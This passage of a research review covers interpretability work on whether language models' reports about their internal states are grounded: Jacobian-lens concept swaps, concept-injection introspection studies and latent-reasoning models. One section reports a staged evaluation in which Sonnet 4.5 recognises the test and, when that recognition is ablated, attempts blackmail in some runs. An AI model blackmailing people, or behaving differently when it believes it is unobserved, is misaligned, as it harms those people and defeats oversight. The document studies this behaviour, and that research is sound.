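The split puts whatever promotes words in the J-space part, so we should expect that part to do better. Even so, the gap between 59% and 5% is large, given that the other part holds 93% of the variance. Most of what the model represents about rugby apparently has almost no direct influence on whether it names rugby.

In a further experiment, the researchers edited the hidden states only while the model was reading the user's message, not while it was writing its report. They told the model that they might have implanted a thought, and added one token's direction. When they added "lightning", the model later reported lightning, without saying the word earlier in its reply. It reported the implanted concept in most trials. Other teams have run many experiments of this kind, with mixed results. In this one, the researchers also identified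 the 1% of attention heads (the units that move information between positions) that best copy J-space directions. With those heads switched off, the rate at which the model reported the concept fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off an equal number of random heads in the same layers didn't lower it. So these heads probably carry much of the information from a hidden state at one position to a report at another.

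### Changing a step the model never writes

The reasoning tests are less circular because the expected answer differs from the word the researchers swap in. The lens finds "ant" by its effect on saying "ant", which doesn't involve the number 6. When swapping in "ant" produces 6, some later part of the model must have looked up the number of legs for the new animal.

The team wrote 50 two-step questions like the one about the spider and replaced each hidden step with a random alternative of the same kind. They counted a swap as a success only if the predicted answer became the model's first choice. Swaps succeeded on 54% of the questions in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which are small, medium and large models from late 2025. With only 50 questions, Haiku's lower rate could be partly due to chance.

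Some individual cases are harder to explain away than the averages. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens showed "fight" before the model had begun the second line. Swapping it for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the edit also altered the word before the rhyme. In another test, the model had to repeat or switch its last choice between A and B, depending on whether the outcome had made it "happy" or "sad". Swapping the lens contents for "repeat" and "switch" with each other reversed its choice in both directions.

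When Sonnet 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. If 42 is the input to the last step, replacing it with 63 should give 63 + 7 = 70. If 21 is the input to the doubling, replacing it with 63 should give 63 × 2 + 7 = 133. The model gave both predicted answers. Putting the same number in at two different steps led to two different results, which is hard to explain unless each step feeds the next operation. Replacing the concept "doubled" with "tripled" also gave the expected answer, 21 × 3 + 7 = 70. But swapping the original 4 or 17 did essentially nothing, so the first addition seems to take place outside the J-space. If the model described its working as "I added 4 and 17, doubled the result and added 7", swaps could confirm that account only from the 21 onwards.

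#### Did the swap smuggle in the answer?

If the direction for "ant" contained a little of "6", the swap could have inserted the answer directly. The researchers checked this by comparing two edits, one that swapped the steps and one that swapped the answers, over different ranges of layers. If swapping the steps worked only by inserting the answer, both edits should take effect at the same depth. Instead, swapping the steps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, as expected if the model works out the animal first and then the number of legs.

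The timing also counts against a subtler alternative. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind raises it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of invited responses. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could combine a general "Frenchness" with a general "capital city" and reach Paris without using France as an intermediate step. "France" and "Paris" would then both be rough stand-ins for Frenchness, and swapping either should work about equally well at any given layer. Nanda thinks this is unlikely because, in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate step worked much better than swapping the answer.

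#### What the clamp adds

The model might also hold the hidden step in other forms that work just as well, so a successful swap doesn't show that the J-space is special. To test this, the researchers built a probe for each hidden step without using the lens and split it, as before, into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part explained roughly 10 to 15% of the probe's variance. On a set of 90 two-step questions, swapping only that part produced the predicted answer 61% of the time, about the same as swapping the plain token directions (60%). Swapping the much larger remainder produced it 28% of the time.

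That 28% could mean that the remainder drives some answers directly, or that later layers read "China" from the altered remainder and write it into the J-space, which then drives the answer. To test this, the team repeated the swap of the remainder with the step's J-space coordinates clamped at their original values. The success rate fell from 28% to 6%, or from about 25 questions to about 5, so most of the effect went through the J-space. But the clamp also keeps the original concept in the J-space at full strength, which favours the original answer. The 6% therefore shows that the remainder can rarely change the answer when the J-space still holds the original concept. The remainder could still contribute when the two agree.

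### When what the model says and what it does come apart

The researchers next gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages of prose without naming the language, and asked it to do several things with each. For a Spanish passage, they swapped the model's hidden representation of "Spanish" for that of "French" at the tokens of the question. The model then said the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and its answer for the currency before the euro became the franc. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and still noticed when a French sentence had been inserted into the Spanish text. Across eight passages, the stated language and the answers that depended on it followed the swap almost every time, while the model's continuations and its detection of inserted sentences hardly changed.

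"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all of these tasks, so anyone who only read the hidden states might have assumed that the concept had the same role in each. The swap covered the question, but the Spanish passage was still in the prompt, and the model could pick up the language from it again. The experiment shows that the writing doesn't depend on the label "Spanish" at the swapped positions, but it is weaker evidence about labels elsewhere.

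The second separation is between the line length a model reports and where it breaks lines. When a passage has lines of roughly equal length, a model that continues it will break its own lines at about the right column, so it must keep some sort of character count. The team swapped every count in the forties for the corresponding one in the sixties, this time at every position. In one example, the stated length went from 46 to 65 (an exact exchange would have given 66). When asked only for the first letter of the count, the model answered S, for "sixty", instead of F, for "forty". The line breaks did not move. Results were similar across eleven passages.

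While the model was continuing the text, numbers were almost entirely absent from the lens, so the swap had little to change. They appeared when the question called for a count. The same thing happened with grammar. The model used the past tense when it continued a story set in the past, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked when the events took place.

#### What this means for a report

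Suppose we ask the model why it continued the passage in Spanish, and it says it recognised the passage as Spanish. The model clearly uses the fact that the passage is in Spanish when it writes, but the experiment suggests that it reports from a label that is a separate copy of that information. If we changed the label, the model would probably say it had recognised French while still writing in Spanish. The report would be grounded, because it follows a real hidden state, but it would be wrong about why the model wrote in Spanish.

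The line-length case is worse in one respect, because asking the model for an explanation may create the hidden state that the explanation draws on. A model that said "I broke the line there because it had reached 46 characters" could be right about the length and could be drawing on a real hidden state, but that state may not have existed when the model broke the line. To avoid testing a state that the question created, an investigator has to intervene on the original run, before asking for an explanation.

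The copies usually agree, and when they do, the report is right about the facts even if it comes from the wrong copy. But they can disagree even when no one intervenes on the hidden states. The researchers showed the model some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was written in Python. "Python" rose sharply in the lens, but the output of a probe of the remainder, trained to tell the two languages apart, barely changed. Real Python code changed it a lot. So an instruction can change the label that a report draws on while barely changing how the model represents the text itself.

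The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache compare this to people, whose explanations also don't always match their actions. A visual illusion may change how big someone says an object is without changing how they reach for it. They suspect that the same mismatch accounts for Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying, but they say there isn't enough evidence yet.

One experiment gives a rough guide to which behaviours use the J-space. The team removed the ten strongest token directions at each position, sparing the words that the model was about to say, and tested the model on a range of tasks. Performance on two-step questions fell to near zero when the removal was heaviest. Translation, summarising and analogies suffered badly, while judging sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage were nearly unaffected. Performance on grade-school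 maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. This suggests that reports about silent multi-step reasoning are more likely to name a state that affects the answer than reports about quick classifications. But the researchers concede that they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will use the J-space.

The effect of altering even a single concept can depend on depth. In one experiment, researchers gave the model sentences that implied a country without naming it, then asked it to name either that country or any other. Removing the implied country's direction in the earlier part of the usable layers barely affected the model's ability to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to name that country when asked for a different one. Removing the same direction in the later layers made the model less likely to name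 the implied country under either instruction. A test at a single depth could therefore find that the concept matters for one task and miss that it matters for the other.

### Which experiments test the report and the behaviour together?

Most of the evidence that one edit changes both the answer and the report comes from comparing separate experiments.

| Experiment | Did the team measure what the model said about its state or the text? | Did they measure other behaviour? | On the same text? |
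|---|---|---|---|
| Item the model picked | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| Two-step questions | No | Yes | Not applicable |
| Language of a passage | Yes | Yes | Same passage, separate runs |
| Line length | Yes | Yes | Same passage, separate runs |
| Staged blackmail scenario | Yes, through unprompted remarks | Yes | Same run |

After the spider prompt and others like it, nobody asked the model how it had reached its answer, so we don't know whether it would have mentioned the ant. In the language and line-length experiments, the passage stayed the same but the question changed, and the question itself affects what the model loads into the J-space. The questions were also about the text ("which language is this?"), not the model's own reasoning.

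The blackmail scenario comes closest to testing both at once. Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. The scenario is artificial, and in 71% of runs the model remarked in its written reasoning that it was a test. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, both what the model said about its situation and how it acted changed. The remarks dropped to 3% of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

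Suppose the model had said it refused because it recognized the test. The edit would support that explanation only in part. In the other 167 runs, the model still didn't attempt blackmail, usually giving ethical reasons, so its refusal depended mostly on something else. The edit was also an ablation, which is a weaker test than a swap.

A joint test would follow the spider-to-ant swap with a request for the model's account, and guard against the model guessing "ant" from the answer 6. Two findings suggest that such a test would often succeed, though this remains a prediction. The same kind of token direction drives reports on some prompts and unspoken reasoning steps on others. In the study's training experiment, teaching a model what to say if interrupted also changed how it behaved without interruption.

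### Why some swaps fail

The overall success rates average over large differences between kinds of concept. To test whether the same edit would work for different questions, the team swapped the hidden concept "France" for "China" in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent, and the model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. They repeated this with four kinds of concept, looking up four facts for each. The answer that fit the new concept ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

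Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials. Swaps between months sometimes worked, those between animals rarely did, and those between number words failed in all 48 trials at normal strength. When a swap failed, the model usually gave the correct answer for the original concept, as though the edit had been too weak or in the wrong place. Failures were most common when the original concept had appeared only faintly in the lens before the swap.

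The researchers offer two explanations for the failed number swaps. The model may handle small integers outside the J-space, or it may hold them there in a form that doesn't match the directions for the number tokens. The arithmetic example fits the first explanation fairly well, since swaps worked on the computed 21 and 42 but not on the 4 and 17 that the model read from the prompt, but it doesn't rule out the second. A failed swap on a faint concept is almost no evidence about whether the model's report was true, so researchers should check how strongly the concept appears in the lens before running the test.

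Some failures probably occur because the lens is limited to single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". The team therefore built a "template lens". They collected passages in which a given word would come next, averaged the model's hidden states at that point, and corrected for the average over other words. They used the resulting directions to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven while the model answered a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, and its answer for the composer's nationality changed from Russian to German. Swapping only the first fragments of the two names didn't work. On two-step questions, the template lens did about as well with long words as with short ones, while the original lens did much worse with long words. But the template lens sometimes shows the answer too early, as the tuned lens does, which is a serious fault in a tool for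 finding intermediate steps.

Even with a longer vocabulary, a readout that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. Many reports describe relations, such as "I ruled out the beetle because it has six legs", but swapping single concepts can test only the individual concepts in those reports.

### Outside objections and replications

Butlin, Shiller and colleagues study AI consciousness, but their concern about how the lens selects directions doesn't depend on that question. Because the lens selects directions that have a large effect on the output, their shared influence doesn't show that they belong to a single system. One group might matter for arithmetic and another for creative writing, through quite different mechanisms. If so, a successful swap of countries would be poor evidence that a similar test would work on, say, a model's reasons for choosing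 a metaphor.

They also point out that the J-space at best approximates whatever the model uses. A vocabulary contains separate tokens for "Dog", "DOG" and "chien", and tokens such as "!" that hardly name a concept. The model may well have one representation for all three dog tokens, and perhaps different ones for a dog that bites and a dog that someone bites. The lens would miss that last distinction, which a report could depend on.

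Nanda thinks that these errors matter more for interventions than for reading. If a token direction only partly matches the model's own concept, removing it leaves some of the concept behind. Researchers can compensate with a stronger intervention, but that also amplifies the wrong part of the direction. Failed interventions are therefore less informative than successful ones, because a faulty direction can easily leave the answer unchanged but is unlikely to turn 8 into exactly 6 by accident. He also suggests why some behaviour might bypass the J-space. A shared direction is useful when many parts of a model use the same concept. If only one part reads it, the part that writes the concept and the part that reads it can use a format that no other part uses. That would fit the model that kept writing Spanish.

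He also reports that his team has reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from a different developer. This matters because the main experiments all used Claude models, whose internals outsiders can't inspect. But on some of the prompts he looked at, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step. For those prompts, the timing argument against "Frenchness" doesn't hold, and the model may never have taken the step.

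Others can now run the same tests, because Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, announces public code and a demonstration on open models. The online article *J-Space* (2026) describes an early use of the lens on Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, with a prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" was the top word in layers 22 to 24 of 34, and then the readout changed to "legs" and "claws". The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The step can therefore be decoded in a small model, though a readout alone can't show that Gemma uses it.

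## Do models report a thought that researchers have implanted?

In the experiment that swapped "ant" for "spider", researchers did not ask the model which animal it had used. Other experiments ask this kind of question directly. Researchers add a concept to a model's hidden states while it processes unrelated text, then ask whether it detects anything. Because they chose the concept, they know the correct reply. Some models sometimes report an implant, and they rarely report one when there is none. But they often seem to detect something unusual without being able to identify it, and even a correct reply falls far short of explaining how the model reached an answer.

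### How concept injection works

The method, concept injection, comes from the work in which Lindsey set out the requirements of accuracy, grounding and internality. Anthropic first published that work in October 2025. Lindsey used a difference of means to find a direction for a word such as "dust", subtracting the average hidden state for other words from the hidden state just before the model replied to "Tell me about dust".

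The injection is ordinary steering at one layer. It starts just before the question and continues until the end of the model's reply. In the prompt, the model is told that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so in half of the trials. The question is whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

The yes-or-no part of the question addresses the "love" problem, where a model pushed towards a word uses that word to finish its sentence. Pushing a model towards "dust" makes it more likely to write "dust", but there is no obvious reason why it should make "yes" more likely than "no". To answer "yes" for the right reason, the model has to register something about its state and base its answer on that. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, named the right concept,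 and wrote coherently. Another Claude model graded the trials.

### What the Claude models reported

Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the most capable models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. The typical rate across strengths and layers was lower. Without an injection, the production Claude models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%. Both Opus models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

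The model failed in several ways. When the injection was weak, it usually said it detected nothing. Sometimes it denied detecting a thought but mentioned the concept anyway. With "ocean" implanted, it said there was no injected thought and added that the ocean was calm. When the injection was strong, the concept dominated the reply, and a model with "dust" implanted described a speck of dust as though it could see one. In some runs, mostly with injections in later layers, the model first denied detecting a thought, then abruptly wrote the concept's name and changed its answer to yes. Lindsey didn't count those runs as successes, because the model could have noticed the odd word in its own text.

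The results seem to depend heavily on how a model is trained after its initial training on text. None of the models that had only the initial training scored above its own false-positive rate. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often claimed to detect thoughts when none had been implanted.

The model might also say yes because the injection makes it more likely to talk about dust, and under this prompt, claiming to detect a thought is the easiest way to bring dust up. Lindsey tested this by adding an instruction to talk about any concept the model chose if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 could then mention dust with either answer, but it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. Explaining the experiment did help. When Lindsey only asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies gave any sign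 of the implanted concept.

Two results suggest that detecting an implant and naming it may be separate abilities. The model detected some random vectors, but they had to be about four times as long as the best concept vectors, and even then it reported a thought in only 9 of 100 trials. It also detected reversed concept vectors, which point away from the concept and have no obvious meaning, about as well as normal ones when they were at the right strength. In both cases, the words the model reported followed no visible pattern.

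### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They scored detection and naming separately, counting only replies that made sense. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen detected an injection in 53.9% of trials and named the concept in 13.9%, compared with 31.7% and 12.9% for Llama. Neither model gave a false positive, but only 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama had no injection.

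When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it usually said "apple" (3,542 of 4,733 times). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. Even with "apple" excluded, the guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. The models seem to fall back on words they are likely to say anyway. Asked to name a word with no injection, Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97%. If the models had partial access to the content of an implant, we would expect near misses instead, such as "sea" for "ocean".

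The correct answers may not come from detection either. Lindsey's protocol keeps steering the model towards the concept while it replies, so the steering may push a model that has said "yes" into naming the right concept. Lederman and Mahowald tested this by stopping the injection at the end of the prompt. Detection barely changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer, possibly because the steering needed time to override the guess "apple".

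The researchers also improved naming more than detection. In the original conversation, the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok". When the researchers replaced this with the name of the concept they were about to inject, Qwen's rate of correct naming at one layer rose from 6.1% to 23.8%. The largest rise in detection at any layer was 11.4 points. Seeing the word evidently helped the model guess the concept. Without an injection, the out-of-place word produced no false positives in either model, so the models weren't just reacting to strange text in the conversation.

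This changes how we should read Lindsey's 20%. The rule that detection must come first makes the "yes" more reliable, but not the name that follows. The "lightning" experiment with Jacobian-lens directions is better evidence about naming, because the researchers edited only the user's message and the model still named the concept in most trials. So the inability to identify an implant may depend on the model, the prompt, or how well the injected direction matches the format that the model reports from, rather than being general to language models.

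### Why the answer is usually "no"

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, separated the injection from the question more strictly. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a mid-sized open model, only while it processed an opening exchange whose text they had fixed in advance. They then switched the injection off and asked the model about the injection. The model had no steered text to inspect and could reach the concept only through what attention had stored from the earlier positions. They measured the probability of "yes" instead of sampling replies.

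When the researchers gave the model a plain description of the experiment, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, a change too small to notice from the model's replies. They then added a document that explained how a model can draw on earlier hidden states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. A text of similar length about gardening helped much less.

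Results with other prompts make it doubtful that the model had learned from the document where to look. The researchers also asked a vague question, whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", without explaining what they had done. The model got 68% right with no document and 84% with meaningless filler text, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was about the same whether the prompt described the intervention correctly or wrongly called it a change to the model's weights. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

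A better explanation may be that the models tend to deny having implanted thoughts, and that some prompts get around this tendency. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the logit lens at successive layers and found that the signal for "yes" became strong around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last few. Lederman and Mahowald found that in runs where their models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in runs without one.

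Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced a possible cause in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. In their account, "gate" features promote the default answer, "no". "Evidence carrier" features, earlier in the network, respond to the injection and suppress the gates. If they do so strongly enough, the model says "yes". They also found that removing directions associated with refusal increased detection, from 10.8% to 63.8% according to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who also report that false positives rose from zero to 7.3%. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no information about an implant. Similarly, a model's statement that it can't tell how it reached an answer is weak evidence that it lacks that information.

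Information about an injected concept can survive inside a model without appearing in its report. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also gave Qwen a numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. They shuffled the list repeatedly so that a push towards the word "death" couldn't by itself produce the right digit. They read the answers with the logit lens at layer 62, near the end of the network, rather than from the model's output. Perfect identification would carry 3.17 bits of information, and the best prompt yielded 1.66. The readout was correct 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". The information then dropped in the final layers. Lederman and Mahowald object that such readouts show only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

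### Is it just a push towards "yes"?

Lindsey injected the same concepts while Opus 4.1 answered unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no", and the rate of yes answers didn't rise. This tested whether an injection makes the model more likely to say yes to any question, perhaps by making it less certain of its usual answers. If so, the model could appear to detect an injected thought only because its default answer to the detection question is "no".

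The objection is correct for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's raw scores for "YES" and "NO" with and without an injection. After correction for the model's preference for "NO", it seemed to detect strong injections at the first layer with 97.3% accuracy. But the injection moved the scores towards "YES" by 3.19 points on the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, so a general shift towards "YES" explains the apparent detection. The uncorrected scores favoured "NO" by 3.96 points, so on average the model wasn't answering "YES". *Introspection or entropy?*, an online article, applies a similar test to open models and concludes that they don't meet the conditions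 for introspection.

Larger open models fall in between. Lederman and Mahowald found little general bias in theirs, but a good deal of bias on questions that resembled the real one. At many layers, Qwen with an injected thought was as likely to report that another model had received an injection as to report that it had received one itself. Even at one of the more favourable settings, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and reported that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. At the favourable layers, it still detected its own injections more often than this, so bias doesn't explain the whole effect. But the zero false positives in clean trials were clearly too low a baseline.

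Pearson-Vogel and colleagues similarly found that injections hardly affected questions with obvious answers, but shifted the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest shift on the introspection question was 39.1 points. A fair control question must be one the model is unsure about, because an answer it is sure of, such as one about breathing underwater, can be very hard to shift.

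#### Asking where instead of whether

A bias toward answering "yes" can't explain success on a test where "yes" isn't an option. Hahami and colleagues injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which sentence had the stronger injection. They then swapped the strengths, so that a preference for the first or second sentence would cancel out. Llama 3.1 8B, which failed the yes-or-no test, was right up to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In another test, they injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one, and the model was right up to 88% of the time, against 10% for guessing.

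These were the best of many settings, and detection worked only for injections in the first few layers. Accuracy fell to chance for injections after about layer 8 or 10 of 32, while Lindsey's best results came from injections two-thirds of the way through the model. The two experiments probably depend on different mechanisms, although they address similar questions.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, tested whether a model could tell both if a concept had been injected and where. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled tokens, or nowhere, and the model had to give the token's label or answer "none". Only the first token of the model's answer counted, so it couldn't use its own reply as a clue. Three small open models found the right position 44% to 66% of the time, averaged over different sets of labels.

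| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Some results were much worse than the averages. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of clean runs. The researchers also kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so the first column overstates how well the models would do on an arbitrary concept.

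The tests of mechanism are more informative than the scores. In each model, Zou and colleagues found about 32 attention heads in the middle layers ("gate heads") that affected whether the model reported a position at all, and one or two in a later layer ("router heads") that affected which position it reported. When they combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another, the model usually named the second position. When they restored the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection, the model was much more likely to answer "none", even though the router heads still encoded the position.

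The router heads find the altered position by attending to the token just after it. When the researchers redirected this attention to a different position, the model's answer tended to move there too. This is a causal path from an altered state to a report that doesn't pass through the model's written output. The path is rather simple. It indicates where something is different, and the model can use it without identifying the concept there.

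### Altered states or an odd prompt?

Singh and colleagues complained that labels computed from hidden states could be read from the prompt. They accept that an implant can't be, but object that a "yes" from the model is ambiguous. Lindsey's trials were either normal or injected, so "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the length of a hidden state exceeded some threshold would pass the test without introspecting.

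To separate the two readings, the researchers added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt, without intervening on its activations. The prompt told the model that it was obsessed with the concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it. When the only options were "injection" and "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injection on these trials too. The researchers then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options and failed with three.

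So these models don't say "I detect an injected thought" only when someone has intervened on their hidden states. Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models can't introspect, and they note that training could probably teach a model to tell the two cases apart. They couldn't run the test on Opus 4.1 because researchers outside Anthropic have no access to its hidden states.

One reply is that detecting an anomaly can itself be a form of introspection. Zou and colleagues argue that a report counts as introspection if it depends on the internal change, doesn't go through the model's own output and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. By that standard, a model that says "position 6" because of an alteration at position 6 has reported something about its internal state, however simple the mechanism. The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means. Singh and colleagues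 want evidence that the model represents its own states *as* states, and correctly locating an anomaly doesn't provide it.

Zou and colleagues also have evidence against the crudest versions of the anomaly account. When they injected random directions of the same size as the concept vectors, the models found the position less often than chance, so a large disturbance wasn't enough for the models to locate it. Writing the concept's name at one of the ten positions, without injecting anything, also led to few reports of that position. But a single odd word is a much milder manipulation than telling a model that it is obsessed with something. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues say they haven't tested whether the signal they found would pass the three-way test.

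A model that correctly reports "spider" gives a useful account of its reasoning whether the idea came from the prompt or from a researcher, so confusing the two sources isn't necessarily a serious fault. The anomaly account is damaging because it implies a mechanism that responds only to concepts that don't belong. When a model works out that the animal that spins webs is a spider, the concept belongs there, so the mechanism would not respond. A model could therefore detect implants and still be completely unable to report ordinary reasoning steps.

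*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 4 December 2026) reviews this work and repeats existing experiments on a wide range of models. It tests how well explanations other than introspection account for the results, and examines how a model's idea of itself as an AI leads it to deny having mental states. Shiller calls the current results "fairly messy" and concludes that these other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection, which weakens the general case for it. The question remains open because the most promising candidates are proprietary models that only their developers can test properly. Shiller says those developers should have to show that their models really differ from the open ones.

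That seems right for claims about introspection in the strong sense. Opus 4.1 had a clean result on unrelated yes-or-no questions, but Lederman and Mahowald's models also looked fairly clean until they faced closely matched ones. Anthropic could run those questions and the three-way test on its own models. There is much better evidence for the weaker claim that an altered hidden state can affect a report without going through the model's text. The experiments on locating injections support it, and a bias towards "yes" can't explain their results.

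### From an implanted concept to an explanation

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to ordinary explanation because it doesn't ask the model to look for an implant. The model reads a sentence and has to say the first word that comes to mind, but the researchers prefill its reply, which means they write it themselves, with an unrelated word such as "bread". They then ask the model whether it meant to say that word or said it by accident. Opus 4.1 normally says it was an accident.

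When Lindsey injected "bread" into the hidden states at the original sentence, before the prefilled reply, Opus 4.1 became much more likely to say that it had meant the word. Injecting a different concept didn't have the same effect, so the choice of concept mattered, not just the disturbance. Injecting "bread" after the reply, while the model read the follow-up question, didn't work either. The model could still copy out the original sentence, so the injection probably hadn't just overwritten the text. The effect was strongest for injections slightly more than halfway through the network. Injections at the layer that had worked best for detection, about two-thirds of the way through, were not effective.

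Lindsey interprets the result as the model checking its earlier activations for an intention to say "bread". The controls do suggest that it consults something from before the reply, but this need not be a record of an intention. The injection may have made "bread" seem closely related to the sentence, and the model may then have judged it a plausible thing to say. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities between recomputing an answer from the text and consulting a stored intention. Whichever is right, the model's account of its own past behaviour depended on hidden states that a reader of the transcript couldn't see.

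The model also explained why the word had come to mind, but incorrectly. It made up a link between the word and the sentence and didn't mention an implant. In one case, the explanation was so strange that the model retracted its claim to have meant the word. The change to the hidden state altered the model's report of its intention, but the reasons it gave were a reconstruction.

A model that named every implant correctly might still be unable to explain its answers. To report "dust", a model needs some sensitivity to a state that represents dust. To explain that it answered 8 because it thought of a spider, it has to pick out "spider" from everything else in its hidden states and correctly describe its role in the answer. Suppose researchers implant "ant" in two runs. In the first, the question is about the number of legs on an animal that spins webs, and the implant changes the answer from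 8 to 6. In the second, the question is about the capital of France, and the implant doesn't change the answer. A model that can explain its answers should cite the ant only in the first run, but a model that can only detect implants could report "ant" in both. Lindsey's experiments don't make this comparison, because they test whether a model can report what is present in it, not what its answer depended on.

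## Do models built to reason without words depend on their latent steps?

A latent-reasoning model might solve a problem and then report that its third latent thought settled the answer. That report is false if none of the model's latent thoughts affects its answers, so it makes sense to check whether they do before testing such reports. For Coconut and CODI, the effect of latent thoughts depends mainly on the task. Without them, both models can still solve puzzles about categories but lose much of their accuracy on arithmetic.

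### Removing every latent thought

Aswal and colleagues trained Coconut and CODI with six latent thoughts each, starting from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. They trained separate copies for GSM8k, which tests grade-school arithmetic, and ProsQA, a set of puzzles that list made-up category relations (every A is a B, every B is a C) and ask which category something belongs to. To solve a ProsQA puzzle, a model has to follow the right chain of links through the graph of these relations.

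The researchers also trained two controls. The first, the filler-token model, followed Coconut's training schedule but never fed a hidden state back. The second kept the feedback but changed the schedule so that 30% of training updates came from stages other than the current one. They then cut the number of latent thoughts to zero at test time and measured accuracy.

| Model | Graph puzzles | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
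|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Coconut, altered schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Filler tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

On the 500 puzzles, Coconut without its latent thoughts got one wrong that it had previously solved, and its results on the other 499 didn't change. On the 1,319 arithmetic problems, it got 391 wrong that it had previously solved, and solved 21 that it had previously gotten wrong.

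The puzzle result casts doubt on an influential suggestion by Hao and colleagues that Coconut's latent thoughts carry out a breadth-first search, holding several branches of the graph at once and gradually narrowing them down. The readouts fit that description, but so do those from the filler-token control, which has no feedback. After four thoughts, the most probable candidate was a correct one in 92.9% of cases for Coconut and 97.3% for the control. If Coconut reported that it had explored several branches and narrowed them down, the readout would seem to confirm it, even though the model answers just as well with no latent thoughts.

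The altered-schedule model does better at arithmetic without its latent thoughts. This may be because it goes back to writing out its steps, as it did in stages that its training kept returning to. Its score of 39.1% is close to the 41.9% that GPT-2 reached when trained to write its steps. If so, removing the latent thoughts moved the reasoning into text.

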